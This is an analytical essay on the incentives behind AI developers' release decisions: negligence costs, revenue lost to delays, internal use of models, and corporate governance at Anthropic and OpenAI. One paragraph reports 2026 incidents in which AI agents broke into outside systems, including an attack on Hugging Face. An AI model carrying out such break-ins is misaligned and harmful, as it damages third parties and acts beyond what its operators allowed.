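The US government has punished Anthropic for being too restrictive. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. *Anthropic's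 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects the dispute might lead other customers to delay or drop purchases. Developers considering restrictions on their own models now know they could lose government business.

### When the company's loss differs from the public's harm

These groups don't punish a company in proportion to the harm it does. Suppose a developer has time to fix only one of two faults before a launch. The first has a 10% chance of producing an offensive answer that spreads online, which would cost the company $2 billion in sales and do $20 million of harm to other people. The company's expected loss is $200 million and everyone else's is $2 million.

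The second fault raises the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, so the expected harm to other people is $1 billion. The company is worth $100 billion and would lose all of it if investigators traced the disaster to its model. The chance that they would is 50%, so the company's expected loss is $50 million. A company that considers only its own losses will fix the offensive answer and leave the second fault, although its expected harm to other people is 500 times as large.

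Insurance may not close this gap. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay had a fault of the first kind. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and users soon got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages. Microsoft withdrew it within about 16 hours and apologised. The posts were offensive but probably did little lasting harm. Microsoft's shares hardly moved, so the company suffered mainly embarrassment.

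Meta had a similar experience with Galactica, a language model for scientists that it opened to the public on 15 November 2022. Users showed that it wrote confident nonsense and invented references, and Meta took the demo down two days later, though it could not take back the weights it had also published. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented references but became very popular. Meta had promoted Galactica as a tool for scientific work, while OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, so people may have judged them by different standards.

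Google's advertisement for Bard showed the chatbot claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had done years earlier. The error did almost no harm to anyone it misinformed, but shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 7.7% on 8 February 2023, the day the press reported it, cutting the company's market value by roughly $100 billion.

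The mistake was probably not the only cause. The Nasdaq index fell by about 1.7% that day, which leaves about 6 percentage points of Alphabet's fall, or roughly $80 billion, to be explained by news about the company. The day before, Microsoft had presented a new version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Google's event in Paris on the morning of the fall offered few details about Bard. Investors may have sold because Google looked careless or because it looked late. The first explanation would lead a developer to test more, and the second to release sooner. Alphabet's shares were back above their earlier price by mid-May.

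The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 harmed outsiders more seriously, but customers do not seem to have reacted much. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, California sued OpenAI and the FTC demanded documents from both companies. Yet OpenAI's sales growth accelerated in the third quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), and sales surged after GPT-6 launched in September.

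Anthropic's growth did slow, but Mowshowitz (2026) gives other reasons in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, including models that users disliked and an impressive rival from OpenAI. Sales at both companies might have grown faster without the break-ins. But if customers had cared much about them, OpenAI should have suffered, because its attack drew the most attention.

### What a delay costs

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the latest figures for Anthropic, and the Hindustan Times article gives those for OpenAI.

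| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion in July to September 2026 | $50 billion a year, at the pace of late November |
| Funds at the end of September | $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments | More than $130 billion on its balance sheet |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | About $895 billion | About $750 billion by the end of the decade |
| Stock-market listing | 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion | Possibly in 2027 |

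Estimates of Anthropic's spending commitments vary because it can cancel some of the contracts. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts the minimum at $417 billion. About $70 billion is due within 12 months. That averages $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than Anthropic's monthly revenue of $5.7 billion in the third quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic would need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup this spending.

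A company that postpones a model still earns revenue from customers who keep using the old one. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 20%, each month of delay would cost about $1.1 billion in revenue, though less in profit. That is still many times the $80 million that a month's delay cost the developer in the negligence example. The loss may also be permanent, since models go out of date quickly. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter.

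Anthropic could afford such a delay. Including the proceeds of its listing and a simultaneous private share sale, it has roughly $237 billion, more than three times what it owes suppliers under these commitments in the next year. A month's delay would not threaten its survival, but a year without a competitive model might drive away customers and lenders while it still had bills to pay.

A poor release can also reduce a developer's revenue. At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its internal forecast, a shortfall of about $1 billion a month. People familiar with the matter mostly blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra some weeks earlier, so the lack of a better model to sell in October may also have reduced revenue. Investors were already becoming cautious, and OpenAI had reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation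 it was seeking.

Investors can change a developer's choice by rewarding whoever comes first. In the two-developer game, a developer that releases while its rival tests earns 10 − c. Suppose that a higher share price raises the 10 to 11.5. A now does better by testing only if

**r < (c − 3.5)/1.5**

where r is again the chance that B releases now. At c = 3.5 the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0. If A thinks B is 40% likely to release, testing still earns it 6.0 on average, but releasing untested now earns 6.6 instead of 5.7. A would release even if it were almost certain that B would test, so reassurance from B would no longer help.

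Investors could also restore the old threshold by punishing careless releases. If the fall in share price after a harmful launch added 0.75 to A's expected loss, c would be 4.25 and the threshold would be 0.5 again. The punishment can be smaller than the reward because A loses c whenever it releases untested, but gets the extra 1.5 only if B waits. The punishment works only if investors respond to the kinds of harm that testing prevents, and the cases above suggest that they react more to bad publicity and to a developer falling behind its competitors.

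### Would laboratories sell their strongest systems?

A company that holds a model back from customers can still use it for its own research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about models that could meaningfully help to develop frontier AI. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

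Twenty of them gave a clear answer on whether companies would offer such models to the public. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or other circumstances. The paper also reports that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. That is a weaker prediction, since a company can reserve its best model and still sell a lesser one.

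| Reason to keep a model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would benefit from it | 12 | Financial pressure | 10 |
| Computing power is scarce | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security, including the risk of distillation | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Outside customers can find valuable uses | 4 |

One start-up founder thought people overestimate how likely laboratories are to keep models secret, because "holding a model back is expensive" and laboratories have to show investors that revenue is growing. A former employee of a leading company argued the opposite, reckoning that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1 million in salaries, so selling that computing to customers would be a waste.

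The interviews are more useful as a list of motives than as a forecast. The counts show how often a reason came up, not how many people found it decisive, and one person could mention reasons on both sides. The sample was not random, and most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part. Only one researcher sorted the answers into reasons.

Anthropic's accounts support the argument for internal use. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that, at list prices, Anthropic's own use of Claude would have cost more than its staff, excluding share-based pay, from April 2026 onwards. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. List prices overstate what it costs Anthropic to run the model, and they do not measure how much its research improved.

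Financial pressure seems to have kept capable models on sale so far. Anthropic sells the models that write most of its own code, and OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 Astra to the public after rating its ability to speed up AI development as High. Outsiders can't tell what either company has withheld.

### Whether the company's structure changes the decision

Some developers have adopted unusual legal structures to resist commercial pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law leaves the balance largely to the directors. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a person harmed by a hasty release cannot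 sue the company for breaching it.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares or refuse to buy more, which matters because the company has large bills ahead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that some investors might value the shares less because of the public-benefit duty.

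The dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that such a structure can affect a company's decisions. Anthropic gave up government business to keep its restrictions, and its directors could defend this as part of the company's purpose. But the decision concerned how a customer could use its models, not whether to release one. The founders also controlled the company and might have made the same decision in an ordinary corporation.

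OpenAI's history is evidence against relying on governance structure. A nonprofit board controlled the company when it released ChatGPT in 2022. Helen Toner, then a board member, later said that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that his dismissal endangered. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but using it risked losing almost all of the company's employees.

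Staff at Anthropic may face a similar conflict of interest. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, while most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. A delayed launch during those months could cost an engineer a lot of money, even if the engineer favoured the delay.

A safety committee is more likely to change a release if it sees the model before launch and has the power to stop it. OpenAI's committee has had that power since at least 2025, but its chairman, Zico Kolter, declined that year to say whether it had ever stopped a release. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a launch can fail an internal review, but it doesn't show what a developer would do with a profitable model that is dangerous to others but not to the developer.

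On the day of Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had found the prospectus more guarded. He read it as playing down the company's willingness to pay for safety and making clear that Anthropic will not slow the wider pace of development alone. The two positions are compatible, because a company can delay an unsafe model without agreeing to fall behind its rivals. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to rivals. Investors who bought shares after reading this would find it harder to claim they had been misled if Anthropic later delayed a model.

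### Whether caution is marketing

Critics have accused developers of exaggerating the danger of their models to make them seem more impressive, including when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. A company can believe its warnings and also enjoy the attention, but concern about danger should lead to different behaviour than a desire for attention.

| What to look for | If caution is mainly marketing | If it is sincere |
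|---|---|---|
| Delays that nobody hears about | None, since they attract no attention | Some |
| Independent tests of the danger | The model is less dangerous than claimed | The results roughly match the warning |
| Internal documents | Staff discuss publicity and prices | Staff discuss harm and how to prevent it |
| A profitable model that endangers outsiders | The company releases it | The company accepts a loss |

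Anthropic kept the first Claude private in 2022. This is hard to explain as marketing, because most people learned of the decision only after ChatGPT came out. The company has since benefited from the story, but it could hardly have planned on that.

Claude Mythos Preview is a less clear case. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show that the model's abilities were real, but Anthropic's choice of famous partners and a high price is also consistent with seeking publicity.

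Anthropic's sales don't clearly show a loss from the Pentagon dispute, even though it looks like a costly sacrifice. The Irish Times cites analyst Henry Blodget's calculation that the company's revenue grew by 88% in February, the month of Trump's order, and by only 4% in September. The newspaper attributes the earlier surge to the coding tool Claude Code. The dispute may have put off potential customers or attracted others who admired Anthropic's stand, and monthly totals can't separate these effects.

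Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, but companies routinely list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the presence of a warning is weak evidence of motive. Its prominence is more informative. If Anthropic thought that frightening claims helped to sell shares, it would presumably have emphasised them, but Mowshowitz found that it played the danger down. This is only modest evidence against the marketing explanation, because frightening claims may impress customers and recruits but not investors.

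Internal documents would be much better evidence, especially any written before a company knew how the public would react. The FTC may obtain some through its subpoenas, but it may never publish them.

A delay gives defenders the same amount of time whatever the developer's motive. The motive matters more to rivals, who have to guess what the developer will do next. Suppose B says it is holding a model back for safety. A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will release now anyway if it is sincere, and a 70% chance if it only wants publicity. If A considers the two motives equally likely, it estimates a 40% chance that B will release. With c = 3.5 and the original prize of 10, A tests its model. If past exaggeration has made A 80% sure that B only wants publicity, the estimate rises to 58%, and A releases its model untested.
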